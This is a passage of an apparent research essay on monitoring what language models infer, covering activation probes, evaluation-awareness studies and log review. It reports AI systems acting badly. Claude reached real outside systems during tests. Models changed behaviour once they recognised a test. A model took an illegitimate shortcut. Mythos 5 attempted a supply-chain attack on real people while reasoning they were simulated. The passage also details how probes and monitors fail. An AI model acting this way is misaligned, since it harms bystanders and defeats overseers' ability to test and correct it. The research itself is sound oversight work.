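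Log review has worked in practice for a different kind of question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in an overlooked set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses. Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts (about 2%) and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

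This two-stage design suits the problem because a model can hardly reach an outside system without an address appearing somewhere in the log. But a task the model infers may leave no such trace. If the first stage searches for words, it may never pass the second reader a transcript in which several records, each unremarkable alone, together imply an objectionable rule.

In practice, monitors seldom rely on the prompt alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The loan model's refusals would be part of that evidence, and a reviewer who compared enough of them could discover the rule without guessing it from the prompt. But the reviewer can only compare refusals after the model has made them, so this helps less when a single action can do serious harm.

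### Reading the task from activations

If the text doesn't determine which rule the model is using, a monitor could look for the rule in the model's activations. The simplest design is a probe. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for whether a prompt is a test by computing

v = (mean activation on test prompts − mean activation on real-use prompts) / length of that difference

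and scoring a new activation h by the product v · h. They did this for six training datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes, and chose the best one per dataset on a separate set of labelled prompts. As baselines, they used classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and probes that pointed in random directions.

To turn the score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the one that maximises

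J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

on the same prompts they used to evaluate the probe. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it gives both kinds of error equal weight. Suppose a probe catches 80% of the cases it should and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so that J is 0.7. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are real cases, it raises 80 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. AUROC has the same limitation, since it doesn't depend on how rare the cases are.

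Li and colleagues' probes identified simple tasks almost perfectly, but monitoring a model would be harder. The probes classified prompts into 14 known tasks, and the test prompts used the same template as the training prompts. Given a fifteenth task, such a probe would still output one of the 14. To build a probe for "refuse people from the South", someone would first have to think of that rule and collect examples of the model using it.

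Sparse features avoid part of this problem because an autoencoder learns its dictionary without task labels. A monitor could watch for features like the task-execution ones that Kharlapenko and colleagues found in Gemma 1 2B, and it could flag unfamiliar combinations for review. People still have to work out what each feature means, and a rule without its own feature would be easy to overlook.

Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations in words. They give it a recorded activation in place of a word's usual vector, along with a question such as "What task is the model about to do?". They train it on activations whose correct description is known. They don't have to list the possible tasks beforehand, so its output could in principle be "refuse applicants from the South".

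Such an answer is hard to check. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so a capable describing model could recover the four loan records from it and work out a rule itself. It would then be presenting its own interpretation of the text as a report on the model's internal state. To rule this out, a researcher could collect descriptions on prompts that fit two rules, then check whether the descriptions predict the model's answers to queries on which the rules disagree.

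### A task the model represents but doesn't use

Even a correct reading of a model's activations may pick up information that has little influence on its output. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts until models did worse than chance at judging whether they were being tested. Probes on the activations still separated test prompts from non-test prompts with an AUROC above 0.98. A monitor that relied on the probes would have reported a distinction that the models didn't make in their answers.

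Steering along the representation at several layers at once did change the models' performance on three other tasks, while steering in random directions did not. Nayan and colleagues also compared their measures of test awareness across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. A supervisor can therefore learn little from a high probe score about whether a model's behaviour will change.

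### A signal that lasts for a few tokens

The state that makes a model perform a task tends to appear just before the answer, so a monitor that reads the model's state only at the start of the prompt can miss it. Kharlapenko and colleagues' task-execution features, for example, were active mostly on the arrows before the answers and almost never on the opening instruction to follow the pattern.

Ordinary conversations have no arrows to mark the spot. Averaging a probe's score over the whole prompt would dilute a brief signal: if it lasts for one token out of 2,000, the average retains a two-thousandth of it. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 tokens is

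1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Errors at neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the threshold would still have to be much stricter than one chosen for a single position.

A monitor could instead read the decodable form of the task, which is easier to find because it persists through the prompt. However, this form's connection to behaviour is less certain.

### A probe that learns the layout

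The clearest failure across formats is in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated layout from purpose using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She had another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and took casual test prompts from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. She trained a standard probe on only benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

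| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so tone wasn't the cause.

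The paired probe may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, although Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept. All the real requests came from one collection of chatbot conversations, and all the test prompts came from other datasets. Both the paired probe and the standard probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as real use, whereas the probes of Nguyen and colleagues had consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests without being trained on them. Probes that supposedly detect the same thing can therefore give opposite results on similar material.

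A monitor should report what the model has inferred, which may differ from the truth. Nayan and colleagues asked the same Llama model to classify Devbunova's prompts, and it too relied on layout. It correctly identified over 90% of the benchmark-style tests but almost none of the benchmark-style real requests. So when the standard probe labels a real request rewritten in benchmark style as a test, the label is wrong but may match what the model inferred. Similarly, the paired probe could classify the prompts accurately and still misrepresent what this model infers about them. To evaluate a probe for oversight, researchers would have to compare its output with the model's behaviour as well as with the true labels.

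Davidson and colleagues draw a similar lesson for tasks. Because few heads carry both instructions and demonstrations, they expect that it will be hard to monitor task inference in one way for every kind of prompt. The outputs of these shared heads become more alike across the two kinds of prompt in later layers, so a monitor that reads those layers might transfer better between formats, although late layers increasingly represent the answer itself.

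### Inferring that a situation is a test

Evaluation awareness is the most closely studied case of a model inferring something about its circumstances that the prompt may not state. An invented company, an unusually tidy set of files and a password left in plain view could each occur in real work, but together they suggest that someone is testing how the model behaves. A reviewer of the prompt may notice the same clues, but can't tell from them whether the model drew that conclusion.

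Researchers have found evidence that many open models internally distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 200 evaluation prompts and 200 prompts from real conversations, and the probes at the best layer scored above 0.7 in every model tested. They already worked on base models, before any training to act as an assistant, and worked much better after supervised fine-tuning. Models therefore do not seem to learn the distinction only from safety training. But a score of 0.7 means that a real prompt outranks a test in 30% of comparisons, and the format problem may apply to these probes too.

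Model size also has some effect. Chaudhary and colleagues' probes improved along a power law in models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues instead asked models to judge transcripts, and found that a tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07 and that instruction tuning mattered more. The results may differ because the probes measure what the activations contain, while the transcript judgments measure the models' outputs.

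Released models give more direct signs in their written reasoning. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier.

The highest recent rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, summarises its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The report doesn't specify whether the figure comes from written reasoning or from activations, but it does say that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading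 its chain of thought.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower and is based on the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.

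| Model | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs | Not specified |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Activations |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Noted that a scenario was probably fictional | Written reasoning |
| Open models | Probes score above 0.7 | Activations |

The 96% and the 43% are compatible, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, and because the two figures come from different sets of tests. The 43% is closer to what a supervisor needs to know, but it depends on the judge's view of what caused each choice. As cheema points out, it also omits how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the awareness made the model look safer or less safe.

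Written reasoning and internal states may still be related. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that models with better internal representations of the distinction also tended to mention it more often. A supervisor can't count on this, because models increasingly work things out without writing them down. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Concluding that a scenario looks staged is probably much easier than solving such problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

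### When the inference changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for oversight if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on safety tests and on comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during a long task. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave well only when tested.

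The gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified what the test was for. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model infers the purpose of a test much as it infers the task from a prompt with demonstrations, and then acts on what it inferred. A probe that detects only "this is a test" would miss what the model takes the purpose to be, which is what changed the success rate.

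One result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut to complete a task in 34% of runs, and in 7% after the author added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author describes the work as tentative, and this comparison involves a single environment. The result may also be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line tells the model part of the purpose by saying what the benchmark measures.

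The open models don't fit a single scale from "test" to "real" either. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 of them, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt added that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it added that a grader would assess the response. The two additions point in opposite directions on that scale, but both made the models more cautious.

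A model can also be wrong about its situation, with consequences outside the test. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. A reviewer who read only the prompt would have made the same mistake. The prompt does at least help explain the behaviour, because it contains the false belief.

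In a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The model thus described the same situation differently when asked directly than in its reasoning during the task, and it acted as though the targets were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour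 as evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.
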